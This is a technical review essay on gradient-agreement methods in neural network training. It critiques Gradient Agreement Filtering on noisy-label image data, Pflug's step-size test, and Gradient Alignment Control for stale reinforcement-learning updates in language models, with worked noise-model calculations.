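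Wrong labels should increase the share of microbatch pairs that fail the filter. Early in training, a network gives all 100 classes about the same probability. Changing 60% of the labels to random other classes then shrinks the true gradient G to about 39% of its clean-label length, and |G|² to about 16% of its clean-label value, while the typical gradient of a single example stays about as long. A cosine similarity of 0.10 between clean microbatches would fall to about 0.017. The cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, would rise from 0.90 to about 0.98, so a typical pair would pass a threshold of 0.97 with clean labels and fail it with 60% wrong labels.

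A simpler explanation for the results is that GAF delays the memorization of wrong labels by making fewer updates. At 200 images per iteration, 500,000 iterations amount to about 2,000 passes through the 50,000 training images, ten times as many as in the recipe above. That gives a network trained with plain averaging plenty of time to memorize wrong labels. Skipping most updates at random would also delay memorization, and GAF probably skips the most when many labels are wrong.

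The learning-rate schedule also complicates the comparison, because the two runs may differ in learning rate as well as in which gradients they use. A skipped update doesn't advance the schedule, so a GAF run may keep a high learning rate for longer than the baseline does. Once the learning rate is cut, the temperature effect lowers agreement. If a tenfold cut raises the noise scale tenfold, an agreement of 0.05 falls to about 0.005, and GAF rejects most of the updates it accepted before.

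Three additional baselines would help separate these explanations. One would skip random updates at the same rate as GAF, and another would average every gradient but stop after as many updates as GAF completed. The third would stop plain averaging at its best validation accuracy. The CIFAR-100N-Fine baseline levelled off at 52.1%, but the paper doesn't report whether its accuracy was higher earlier in training.

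Random skipping should be tested because randomness in updates can help by itself. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) found that randomly masking parameter updates can substantially improve the pre-training of language models. Its method, Magma, adds a measure of how well the gradient aligns with momentum and improves results further. Comparing Magma with random masking can separate the benefit of alignment from that of randomness, which the GAF experiments can't do. However, masking the updates to some weights isn't the same as skipping a whole update, so random skipping might not have matched GAF.

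### The claim of less compute

Chaubard and colleagues claim that GAF can cut computation by nearly an order of magnitude. They base this on a comparison of batch sizes, in which GAF with microbatches of 100 beat averaging at every size they tried, up to 1,100. Small microbatches reduce the work per iteration and need less memory, but total computation also depends on the number of iterations.

On CIFAR-100, both methods converged after about 270,000 iterations. On CIFAR-100N-Fine with microbatches of 100, averaging levelled off by 150,000 iterations (30 million processed images). GAF reached 61.4% after 600,000 iterations (120 million images) and was still improving slowly.

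GAF ended with higher accuracy, so these totals don't show that it needs four times as much data for the same result. That comparison requires the number of images GAF needed to match the best averaging run, which the paper doesn't give.

Skipping an update saves little computation because GAF has to compute both gradients before it can compare them. Higher accuracy with small batches could still be useful to a developer who has only one or two GPUs and time for a long run, but the results give no reason to expect GAF to reduce the computation needed for a large training run.

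### Why the gain fades with larger microbatches

Filtering's advantage over averaging shrank as the microbatches grew from 100 to 500 images. Chaubard and colleagues suggest that larger microbatches average over more noisy examples, which makes good and bad batches harder to tell apart, so they recommend small microbatches.

Based on the agreement formula, the threshold τ may be part of the problem. At a noise scale of about 3,200, two microbatches of 100 images have an expected distance of 0.97, which is the usual threshold. With 500 images each, the expected distance is 0.87, so a threshold of 0.97 would accept almost every pair. To stay equally strict, τ would have to fall to about 0.87, far below the lowest value in the search.

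The reported thresholds fit this explanation. The best τ was 0.97 for microbatches of 100 and 0.95 for every larger size. Since 0.95 was the lowest value tested, the optimum for those sizes may be lower, and GAF might work better with large microbatches than the paper suggests. A threshold that depends on the batch size, or one that targets a fixed share of skipped updates, would be a fairer test. Chaubard and colleagues propose adaptive thresholds as future work, but they mean thresholds that adapt during training rather than to batch size.

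### Comparison with other methods for wrong labels

Chaubard and colleagues mention several other methods for training on data with wrong labels, including co-teaching, in which two networks help select clean examples for each other, and DivideMix, which tries to separate clean from mislabeled examples during training. They say these methods require a lot of computation but don't run any of them on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-100N-Fine, so their experiments can't show whether GAF is competitive.

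The argument about extra computation doesn't apply to every alternative. Some methods only replace the usual cross-entropy loss with one that limits the influence of labels to which the network assigns very low probability. This requires no second network and almost no extra computation. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares such losses on CIFAR-10. The table includes two of them, generalized cross-entropy and a combination of normalized and reverse cross-entropy.

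| Random wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Normalized + reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 75.5% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 58.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 39.2% | 68.4% | 79.2% |
| 80% | 19.0% | 25.8% | 55.3% |

With 60% of labels wrong, changing the loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 40 points. This isn't directly comparable to GAF's 19-point gain on CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. But it shows that doubling the accuracy of ordinary training under heavy label noise isn't unusual, and that the GAF paper should have included at least one of these losses as a baseline.

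GAF also closely resembles other methods that work on gradients, such as Chatterjee's clipping rule, which Chaubard and colleagues don't cite. That rule treats each weight separately, so it can still update the weights on which most examples agree. GAF applies one test to the entire network, so conflicting gradients in one large layer can block useful updates to all the others.

### Replications and later work

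No replication of the GAF results appears to have been published. One outside programmer adapted the method to a single machine, but the description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still lists replicating the CIFAR results as a to-do item (*Gradient Agreement Filtering*). That version compares the gradients of single examples but keeps the 0.97 threshold in its usage example. At a noise scale of 3,200, the expected cosine between two single examples is about 0.0003, a hundredth of what the threshold requires, so anyone using this version would need to choose a new threshold.

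The original developers claim more in their PyPI package description, *Gradient Agreement Filtering (GAF)*, than in the paper. They write that the method "outperforms in all cases" and nearly eliminates the need for a validation set. The experiments don't support either claim. They cover two versions of one image dataset, and GAF used validation data to choose τ and to decide when to lower the learning rate.

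Research on language models has also examined gradient conflict, though mostly without skipping updates. *GRAIN* (2026) studies fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. With ordinary gradient descent, Mistral-7B and Mistral-14B scored from about 10% to nearly 70% on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, depending on the random seed. Gradients were consistently better aligned in successful runs. Between iterations 20 and 160, failed runs had persistent conflicts between batches, while successful runs had fewer than five, mostly early on.

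This makes gradient conflict a promising warning sign of unstable fine-tuning. But skipping the conflicting updates might not have prevented the failures, because a failing run may itself cause gradients to conflict. *GRAIN* combines the gradients of several groups instead of dropping them, which greatly reduced the differences between seeds.

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) also keeps conflicting gradients, but adjusts them before combining them. Each worker trains on its own objective, and the experiments use four or eight workers. One of its rules, PCGrad, removes the part of a gradient that directly opposes another. Workers with different objectives can have different true gradients, so their conflict may persist however much data they process. GAF's microbatches, by contrast, come from the same distribution and share one true gradient, so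 averaging more of them removes the disagreement.

The multilingual method also addresses two practical problems that Chaubard and colleagues left unsolved. Large training systems usually exchange gradients in pieces called buckets, without collecting every worker's full gradient in one place, so the method resolves conflicts within each bucket. PCGrad's result, like GAF's, depends on the order in which it processes gradients. All workers use the same random seed to choose that order, which keeps their copies of the model identical but doesn't remove the dependence on order.

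A gentler alternative is to shrink some updates instead of skipping them. In *MGUP*, Chang and Yuan (2025) use the alignment between momentum and the current gradient to give a fixed share of the weights larger steps. The remaining weights take smaller but nonzero steps, so a weight with a weak but useful signal can still be updated, whereas GAF updates no weights when the whole gradients disagree.

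Chaubard and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to criticisms of their experiments. Chaubard's post *How do we stop SGD+Backprop from memorizing, and learn to generalize instead* defends the broader idea, calling SGD "a memorization optimizer by default" and GAF one way to move away from that, but it adds no new experiments. The publication list on Chaubard's website, where the latest blog post is from September 2025, includes no follow-up to GAF. The next paper listed is about training recurrent networks with zero-order optimization, which doesn't use backpropagated gradients.

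## Agreement between successive steps: Pflug's test and asynchronous reinforcement learning

Gradient agreement filtering compares gradients at the same weights. Since the 1950s, some rules for setting the step size have instead compared gradients from consecutive updates. The cosine between consecutive gradients depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss as well as on signal and noise, so it can be negative in a run that is learning well or close to 1 in a run that is about to fail.

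### How curvature flips the sign

The simplest case has no sampling noise and a single weight w with the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, and one step of gradient descent multiplies both the weight and the gradient by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 1, the step overshoots the minimum and the next gradient has the opposite sign.

| ηh | Next gradient ÷ current gradient | Cosine | Change in loss per step |
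|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −19% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −99% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −75% |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | −1 | −19% |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −1 | +21% |

Learning rates of 0.1/h and 1.9/h lower the loss equally fast, but the cosine is 1 at the first rate and −1 at the second. Training diverges only above 2/h, and the cosine can't be used to predict divergence because it is already −1 below that rate.

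With gradient noise, the weight ends up fluctuating around the minimum, a process that Pflug (1983) analyzed in *On the Determination of the Step Size in Stochastic Quasigradient Methods*. Once this process has settled, the average product of two consecutive gradients is −ηh/2 times the average squared gradient. For two batches at the same weights, the factor is +ηh/2, as on the plateau that Yaida's relation describes. At ηh = 0.1, the two comparisons therefore give −0.05 and +0.05 for the same weights and data.

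*On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion, 2020) shows that when the learning rate is small, the negative value comes from gradient noise, not from the weights bouncing from one side of the minimum to the other. The true gradients at consecutive points still agree on average, and contribute about +ηh/2. The noise contributes about −ηh, because noise ξ in one gradient moves the weight by −ηξ, which changes the next true gradient by −ηhξ, opposite in sign to ξ.

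Large networks also show opposing updates during successful training. *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2025) reports on a ResNet-50 trained to about 76% accuracy on ImageNet. The paper compares the total change in the weights during each pass through the data with the change during the next pass. For much of the run, the angle between the two changes was greater than 90°, apart from short periods around cuts in the learning rate. Momentum made the angle larger, although one might expect it to keep the updates aligned.

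Singh and colleagues also prove that steps on a quadratic loss can oppose each other once the learning rate exceeds roughly the inverse of the largest curvature. This threshold is half the learning rate at which plain gradient descent diverges. Their proof covers single steps without noise, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't fully explain the angles between whole passes.

Changing only the order of the examples may also change the successive-step cosine. After a step on batch A, the gradient of batch B changes by about −ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch B. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, estimates that order-dependent effects made up about 85% of the cumulative gradient length per pass in a network learning modular arithmetic. These effects mostly cancel over many steps when the data is shuffled, but they can add up when the order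 is fixed.

### Pflug's test

Using consecutive gradients to set the step size predates Pflug's paper. Pflug credits Kesten (1958) with a rule for a single variable that reduces the step size whenever two consecutive gradients have different signs.

Pflug first considers gradients without noise. For a convex loss, the inner product between the gradients before and after a step falls as the step gets longer, and reaches zero at the length that lowers the loss the most in that direction. A negative inner product means the step was too long, so Pflug's rule halves the step size. Under mild conditions, the rule reaches the minimum from any starting point. On a quadratic loss, the halving eventually stops, so the step size does not shrink toward zero.

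With noise, the aim is different. The step size should fall once the weights have stopped making progress and only fluctuate at random. Pflug warns that comparing the inner product with zero would then be incorrect. The right comparison is with its expected value on the plateau, which for a quadratic loss and small steps is about

−(η/2) tr(HΣ)/B

This value depends on the curvature and the noise, which are usually unknown. The version that Pesme and colleagues analyze under Pflug's name uses zero instead. It adds up the inner products since the last cut in the learning rate and, after an initial waiting period, cuts the rate again when the sum is negative.

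### Why the sign is unreliable

Pesme and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of convex losses, the expected inner product is positive far from the minimum and negative on the plateau, as Pflug's test requires. But its value on the plateau shrinks as the learning rate decreases, while the random variation of each inner product doesn't.

A single weight with ηh = 0.01 needs roughly 100 steps to reach the plateau, where the average product is about −0.005 times the noise variance. The product of two independent noise terms has a standard deviation equal to the noise variance, so an average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 times that variance, which is 20 times the size of the average product that the test has to detect. The standard deviation falls to the size of that average product only after about 40,000 steps.

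In general, the weights reach the plateau after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, but the test needs a number proportional to 1/η². For a quadratic loss with symmetric noise, Pesme and colleagues prove that a sum over far fewer than 1/η² steps is negative with a probability that approaches one half as η shrinks. They ran a regression problem with 20 weights 1,000 times, and the sum was negative in about half of the runs until the correct time to cut the learning rate. In a single long run, the test cut the learning rate too early so many times that the rate ended up close to zero.

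This randomness may be less of a problem in large networks, because their noise can spread over many more directions. If all directions have equal curvature and the noise has an effective dimension of 1,000, the example needs about 40 steps instead of 40,000. But the curvature of real networks is very uneven, and having more directions doesn't fix that. Suppose a steep direction with ηh = 0.1 has reached its plateau and contributes −0.05 to the expected inner product, while the true gradient in a nearly flat direction is still 0.2 and contributes +0.04. The total is negative, so the test would cut the learning rate even if it measured the expected inner product exactly. A tenfold cut would make progress along the flat direction ten times slower.

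Pesme and colleagues propose deciding when to cut the learning rate by tracking the distance between the current weights and those at the last cut. During steady progress, the squared distance grows between linearly and quadratically with the number of steps, and on the plateau it stops growing. Their rule cuts the learning rate when the slope of the squared distance, plotted against steps on logarithmic axes, falls below a threshold, often 0.6. On several convex problems, the rule matched the best method for each problem with little or no tuning.

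Pesme and colleagues also adapted the rule to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy stopped rising after about 50 passes through the data, but cutting the learning rate then lowered the final accuracy. The distance kept growing until about pass 150. The rule cut the learning rate at around pass 140, and the final accuracy matched that of a hand-tuned schedule. The experiment shows that weights can keep moving usefully after accuracy levels off, but it covers only one network, and they leave open whether the same settings work elsewhere.

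### Stale data in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward for the question from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

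Some answers take much longer to write than others. Synchronous training updates the model only after all the answers are finished, which leaves processors idle. Asynchronous training updates the model while answers are still being written, so each update uses answers from an older version of the model. Staleness is the number of updates between that version and the current one.

Old answers add a bias b to the gradient:

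g = G + b + ξ

Here G is the true gradient for answers from the current model, b is the bias from using answers from an earlier version of the model, and ξ is the noise. GRPO partly corrects for the age of the answers by reweighting them, but some bias remains. Using more answers from the same earlier version reduces the noise but not the bias. If G and b change slowly, the expected inner product of two consecutive gradients is about |G + b|², so a high cosine can come from a useful signal, a shared bias, or both.

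*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the successive-step cosine while training Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on mathematics problems, and recorded when the reward and accuracy collapsed.

| Staleness | Successive-step cosine | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | stays near 0 | none |
| 8 | jumps around step 180 | around step 220 |
| 16 | rises from about step 80 | around step 150 |
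| 32 | swings widely | around step 130 |

None of the collapsed runs recovered. The cosine also stayed near zero in healthy synchronous runs of three other models. After the first 50 steps, its absolute value was at most 0.05 in 98% to 99% of updates for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and in 83% for Llama-3.2-3B. The largest value in any of these runs was 0.13.

The noise model predicts a cosine near zero for batches much smaller than the noise scale. Xu and colleagues instead interpret such a cosine as a sign that the updates explore diverse directions. The noise explanation is simpler and doesn't require any exploration.

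### Gradient Alignment Control

Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) computes the cosine c between each new gradient g and the previous one before the optimizer processes g. The absolute value |c| determines what GAC does next.

| Size of the cosine | Action |
|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | accept the update |
| between 0.05 and 0.3 | project: shrink the part of g along the previous gradient |
| 0.3 or more | skip the update |

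If u is the previous gradient scaled to length 1, the projected gradient is

g′ = (0.05/|c|) (g·u) u + ( g − (g·u) u )

For a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, the projection shrinks the part along u from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the total length falls by only about 2%. If the cosine comes from a direction that both gradients share, the projection removes about 15% of the movement along that direction on average, and at most 25%. Skipping removes all of it. GAC needs little extra computation, but it has to keep the previous gradient in memory.

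Xu and colleagues chose the lower threshold to match the cosines of healthy synchronous runs and set the upper one well above those values. Both thresholds depend on the batch size, which was 256 questions with eight answers each. If a healthy run has a cosine of 0.03 at that size, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.33 for a batch 16 times as large. GAC would then skip many good updates just because the gradients had become less noisy.

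Without noise, the rule fails. On the quadratic loss with a single weight, every cosine is 1 or −1, so GAC would take one step and never move again. GAC also ignores the cosine's sign, so it treats overshooting the same as a shared bias. A cosine of −0.4 leads to a skip, although it doesn't mean that the updates are reinforcing each other.

### Results with stale answers

The main experiments use a staleness of 16 and report average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. M2PO limits how far the model can move from the version that generated the answers, and BAPO adapts GRPO's limits on individual updates.

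| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Stale GRPO | Stale M2PO | Stale BAPO | Stale GRPO with GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 49.3% | 53.7% |

GAC came within 0.5 points of synchronous training for all four models and beat the next-best stale method by about 2 to 4 points. It also remained stable at a staleness of 32, where plain GRPO collapsed. Gaps of half a point mean little, since even with synchronous training the 8B model scored slightly below the 4B model.

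The results don't depend on finely tuned thresholds. Xu and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds on Qwen3-1.7B, and accuracy on OlympiadBench ranged from 24.9% to 27.1%, compared with 23.4% for plain stale GRPO and 27.1% for synchronous GRPO. This is good evidence that GAC works at this batch size and learning rate, at least for mathematics problems.

### Does alignment cause the collapse?

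Xu and colleagues call the rise in cosine a leading indicator of collapse and "likely a causal driver". Their main evidence is that the cosine rises before the reward falls, and that GAC, a method that limits the cosine, prevents the collapse. But the bias from old answers could produce both the high cosine and the collapse. GAC also reduces the total movement of the weights, which alone might prevent the collapse.

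Xu and colleagues did not compare GAC with random skipping at the same rate or with a lower learning rate, so their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. All their runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

Song and colleagues, one of whom helped develop GAC, later tested lower learning rates without it. At fixed intervals, they refreshed the copy of the model that generates the answers, so staleness grew from zero after each refresh. The table shows the update at which the models collapsed, which was the same for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

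| Learning rate | Refresh every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

The product of the refresh interval and the learning rate separates stable runs from unstable ones. Every run in the table with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. With a refresh every 32 updates, lowering the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ kept the 3B model stable for about 1,400 updates. The collapse can therefore be stopped without controlling alignment directly. But these stable runs ended with a cosine near zero, so they don't show that alignment is harmless.

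For Qwen3-8B with a refresh every 16 updates, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ was stable and 2 × 10⁻⁷ was not. The stale methods in the GAC comparison used five times that unstable rate. The data and the type of staleness differed, so the limit may not carry over exactly, but a lower learning rate is the most important missing baseline. It might not beat GAC, because the model would also learn more slowly.

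Among the Llama runs that collapsed, the refresh interval did not affect when the collapse happened. The product of the learning rate and the number of updates before the collapse was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A lower learning rate may therefore only delay a collapse, and a developer has to test for longer to know whether it has prevented one. In the GAC experiments, however, runs with higher staleness collapsed earlier at the same learning rate.

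Song and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain these results. A higher learning rate or greater staleness lets the current model move further from the one that generated the answers, which allows a larger bias. If the bias pushes the weights further in the direction they have just moved, the gap between the two models widens and the bias grows. The loop can sustain itself only above a certain product of staleness and learning rate.

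Such a push could arise from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an older model answered a question correctly 20% of the time and the current model manages 30%. In a simplified version of GRPO with large groups of answers, dividing by the standard deviation of the old answers' rewards multiplies the gradient by 1/√(0.2 × 0.8) = 2.5. With the current model's answers, the factor would be 2.18, so the push towards further improvement is about 15% too strong. On an easy question where the success rate has risen from 70% to 80%, the push is about 13% too weak. Whether the total bias reinforces or opposes recent movement therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are. Song and colleagues haven't measured the sign of this bias in a real run.

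Their cosine measurements also weaken the case for using alignment as an early warning of collapse. At high learning rates, the cosine was elevated for much of each unstable run. Close to the limit, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a refresh every 32 updates, it rose early, fell to about 0.05, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. All three random seeds showed this pattern. Stable runs could also have a high cosine early on, while the reward was improving. If GAC had monitored the unstable run, it would have left many of the updates before the collapse almost unchanged.

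Adam can also move some weights steadily while the cosine between raw gradients stays low, so consistent movement may cause the collapse even if the cosine doesn't rise beforehand. GAC's projection would do little to reduce such movement, because it works on the same raw gradients.

Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't settle the question either. It gives an upper limit on the size of the gradient at the best point of a run. A larger bias raises this limit, but the term for alignment between the bias and previous gradients has a minus sign, so more alignment lowers the limit for a bias of a given size. Xu and colleagues argue that alignment makes the bias grow, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Their result in favour of projection accounts for the bias that projection removes, but not for the useful gradient that it also removes.

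*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, based on individual tokens. An old answer with a below-average score may contain a token that the current model has become very unlikely to write. Every later token then follows text that the current model would hardly ever produce. In experiments with a looser limit on the reweighting of old answers, ignoring the later tokens whose own probabilities had not fallen as far prevented collapse, while ignoring only the unlikely tokens did not.

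Removing the updates from those later tokens was enough to stop the collapse, which is strong evidence that the tokens caused it in that setting. They may also produce the bias that consecutive gradients share. Comparing the successive-step cosine with and without those tokens would test this.

### Opposite responses to the same cosine

GAC skips updates when the cosine is high, the opposite of gradient agreement filtering. With its usual threshold, the filter rejects a cosine of 0.02 and accepts 0.4, while GAC does the reverse. The filter is based on the idea that low agreement is a sign of memorization, and GAC on the idea that high agreement between updates on old answers is a sign of a shared bias.

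A more direct test for bias is to have the current model write new answers and compare their gradient with the gradient of the old answers at the same weights. Both gradients must first be averaged over many batches, as in the comparison with held-out data. If the averages point in different directions, the old answers are biasing the updates, even if consecutive updates agree closely. Song and colleagues list a comparison of stale and fresh gradients among the tests still needed for their explanation.

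## What skipping and rescaling do to the learning signal

When batch gradients disagree, some rules stop training or skip the update, while others enlarge the batch or take a longer step. Two other rules adjust the update itself. *GRAIN* replaces the plain average of several groups' gradients with the weighted average with the shortest length. *PILOT* (2026) describes an optimizer that smooths the successive-step cosine and uses it to set how much each update relies on momentum, on Adam's division by typical gradient size, and on the gradient's sign alone.

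| Rule | Statistic | Trigger | Action | What low agreement is taken to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient disparity | Distance between batch gradients | Fifth rise | Stop training | The network is memorizing |
| Evidence-based criterion | Squared gradient ÷ expected noise | Below 1 | Stop training | The gradient says nothing about new data |
| Gradient agreement filtering (GAF) | Cosine distance between microbatches | Above about 0.97 | Drop the microbatch or skip the update | The network is memorizing |
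| SimiGrad | Cosine between half-batches | Below a target | Enlarge the batch by 10% | The batch is too small |
| AdaScale | Ratio of squared gradient lengths | Every step | Lengthen the step | Extra workers add information |
| Adasum | Inner product of two gradients | Every step | Add gradients rather than average them | Each gradient adds something new |
| *GRAIN* | Inner products between groups | Every step | Reweight the groups | The groups may cancel each other |
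| Pflug's test | Sum of successive inner products | Below zero | Cut the learning rate | Progress has stalled |
| *PILOT* | Smoothed successive-step cosine | Every step | Change the type of update | Recent gradients are inconsistent |
| Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) | Size of the successive-step cosine | Above 0.05, or 0.3 | Shrink the shared part, or skip | Training is healthy |

The next four calculations apply the noise model to simple cases to show how skipping changes what a network learns. They do not come from any of these papers.

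### A threshold can switch training off

Suppose that gradient noise is equally strong in all 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the network used in most of the filtering experiments. The cosine between two microbatch gradients then has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so at any given point in training almost all pairs have nearly the same cosine. GAF's usual threshold accepts cosines of at least 0.03, so a drop in the average cosine from 0.031 to 0.029 cuts the share of pairs that pass from more than 99.9% to less than 0.1%. With microbatches of 100 images, a 7% rise in the noise scale, from about 3,130 to 3,350, is enough to cause that drop.

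A skipped update leaves the weights unchanged, so the next pair has the same expected cosine and will probably fail too. At an agreement of 0.029, only about one pair in 2,000 passes by chance. GAF therefore works much like a rule that stops training when the cosine gets too low, and stopping on the cosine did poorly in Forouzesh and Thiran's tests.

The pairs that pass are hardly better than those that fail. At an agreement of exactly 0.03, about half the pairs pass, and the component of their average along the true gradient is only about 0.02% larger than usual. They pass mainly because their noise happens to point in similar directions.

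Real noise is less even, with Chaubard and colleagues measuring cosine distances of up to 1.6, so a real filter switches less abruptly. But uneven noise can make the selection worse. Suppose every microbatch gradient is either (1, 10) or (1, −10), where the first entry is signal and the second is noise. If two gradients differ, they average to (1, 0), which is pure signal, but GAF skips the update because their cosine is −0.98. If they are identical, GAF applies their average, which keeps all the noise.

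### A filter can silence a minority

Skipping can also change the average direction of training. Suppose that nine in ten examples have the gradient (1, 0), one in ten has (0, 10), and each of two microbatches holds a single example. Both examples are common in 81% of pairs and rare in 1%. The other 18% of pairs are mixed, and GAF skips them because their gradients are perpendicular. Counting a skipped update as zero, the average update is

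0.81 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 10) = (0.81, 0.1)

Without the filter it would be (0.9, 1). The common examples keep 90% of their influence and the rare ones keep 10%.

| Method | Result for a mixed pair | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0.5, 5) | (0.90, 1.00) |
| GAF | skipped | (0.81, 0.10) |
| *GRAIN* | (0.99, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.12) |
| Adasum | (1, 10) | (0.99, 1.90) |

If the rare examples are mislabeled, losing them helps, which fits GAF's gains on images with wrong labels. But if they are correctly labeled and just unusual, such as scans of a rare disease, the network learns much less about them. Because the gradients are the same in both cases, a rule based only on their agreement can't be used to separate mislabeled examples from unusual ones.

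*GRAIN* never skips an update here, but its update points in almost the same direction as GAF's. It uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which gives the long one a weight of only about 1%. A small step along this average lowers the loss on both examples equally fast, consistent with the method's guarantee that no group's loss rises to first order. Adasum has the opposite effect, nearly doubling the influence of the rare examples. AdaScale multiplies the average by one number, so it changes the length of the update but not its direction.

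The effect depends on how the data is divided. With 100 examples in each microbatch, almost every microbatch would contain both kinds, the agreement would be about 0.95, and GAF would accept every gradient. A minority's gradients are most likely to be filtered out when many microbatches contain none of its examples, which can easily happen in language-model training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents the training of a language model with 1.6 billion weights, in which each microbatch held only four sequences of 4,096 tokens. Science and mathematics made up 8% of the text, so many microbatches would have had none. If the gradients of mathematical text pointed in a different direction from the rest, a cosine filter would tend to remove them.

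### A shorter step does more than a skipped one

The strongest case for skipping is that a noisy step can raise the loss. The 2018 formula for the expected loss, which Aach and colleagues also use as their starting point, shows when this happens. If x is the length of a step divided by the length of the best step, the expected reduction in loss, as a share of the largest possible reduction, is

x(2 − x)

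A step half as long or 1.5 times as long as the best one achieves 75% of the largest possible reduction in expected loss. A step twice as long leaves the expected loss unchanged, and only longer steps raise it.

Suppose a learning rate is ideal when the agreement is 0.1. If curvature is equal in every direction, the best step length is proportional to the agreement, so this learning rate raises the expected loss only when the agreement falls below 0.05. At 0.06, the unchanged step still achieves 56% of the largest possible reduction in expected loss, and skipping it would lose all of that reduction. At 0.03, the unchanged step is 3.3 times the best length and raises the expected loss. Skipping it would prevent the increase, but a step 30% as long would lower the expected loss as much as a single step can.

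Shortening steps is also better than skipping some of them when both move the weights equally far on average. Taking one step of length ε and skipping the next gives the same expected movement along the true gradient as two steps of length ε/2, provided that the gradient changes little in between. But the expected increase in loss from noise is

½ε² tr(HΣ)/B for the full step, and ¼ε² tr(HΣ)/B for the two half steps

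Two half steps therefore make the same progress as one full step with half the damage from noise, because they average two batches. Skipping could still outperform rescaling if the accepted batches were much better than the rejected ones.

### What the filter would do to a language model

At a noise scale of one million tokens, the upper end of what Aach and colleagues measured for well-tuned GPT-style models, two microbatches of 32,768 tokens have an agreement of

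1 / (1 + 1,000,000/32,768) ≈ 0.032

This corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.968, just below the 0.97 threshold that Chaubard and colleagues found best for mislabeled images. A small change in the noise scale would therefore determine whether the language model kept training.

The sizes below come from the main phase of the *OPEN-1B* run, except for the 32,768 tokens in this example. The run used 48 GPUs, and each summed the gradients of six microbatches before the GPUs combined their results. The noise scales are assumptions, not measurements from that run.

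| Tokens behind each gradient | Agreement, noise scale 500,000 | Agreement, noise scale 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (one microbatch) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 32,768 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 98,304 (six microbatches on one GPU) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4,718,592 (whole batch) | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If the noise scale were one million and the noise were spread over many directions, a filter that compared single microbatches would reject nearly all of them. It would discard a good update, because the average of all 288 microbatches would have a cosine of 0.91 with the true gradient.

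A filter that compared the GPUs' gradients after each GPU had summed the gradients from its six microbatches would accept them, so the same data at the same weights would pass or fail depending on how the engineers had divided the work.

### Agreement as an alarm

Measuring agreement may be more useful for warning of problems than for deciding which updates to skip. In *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring, before the workers combine their gradients, the spread of the workers' losses, the spread of their gradient lengths, and the average cosine between pairs of their gradients. They fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion weights on eight processors. All the processors shared a random seed in one run, one had a different seed in another, and each had its own in a third.

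The losses and gradient lengths varied more between processors as the seeds diverged. The abstract also reports that the gradients agreed less in direction, but the results include no cosine measurements. The experiment therefore supports monitoring losses and gradient lengths, but not the cosine.

It is also unclear why different seeds should increase the spread. In data-parallel training, workers process different examples even when they share a seed. A shared seed lets them divide one shuffled list, whereas separate seeds can make them repeat some examples and miss others. Under the noise model, this should hardly affect how much two workers' gradients differ on a single step. Repeated runs of each setting would show whether the difference in spread is real.

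The average cosine between workers estimates ρ, so a low value doesn't mean that anything is wrong. A better way to find a faulty processor is to compare each worker's average cosine with the others'. Suppose the normal cosine is 0.03 and the noise has an effective dimension of 1,000. With eight workers, one worker's average cosine with the other seven over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.001. A worker that produced random gradients would average about zero, which would stand out clearly over 100 steps but not in any single step.

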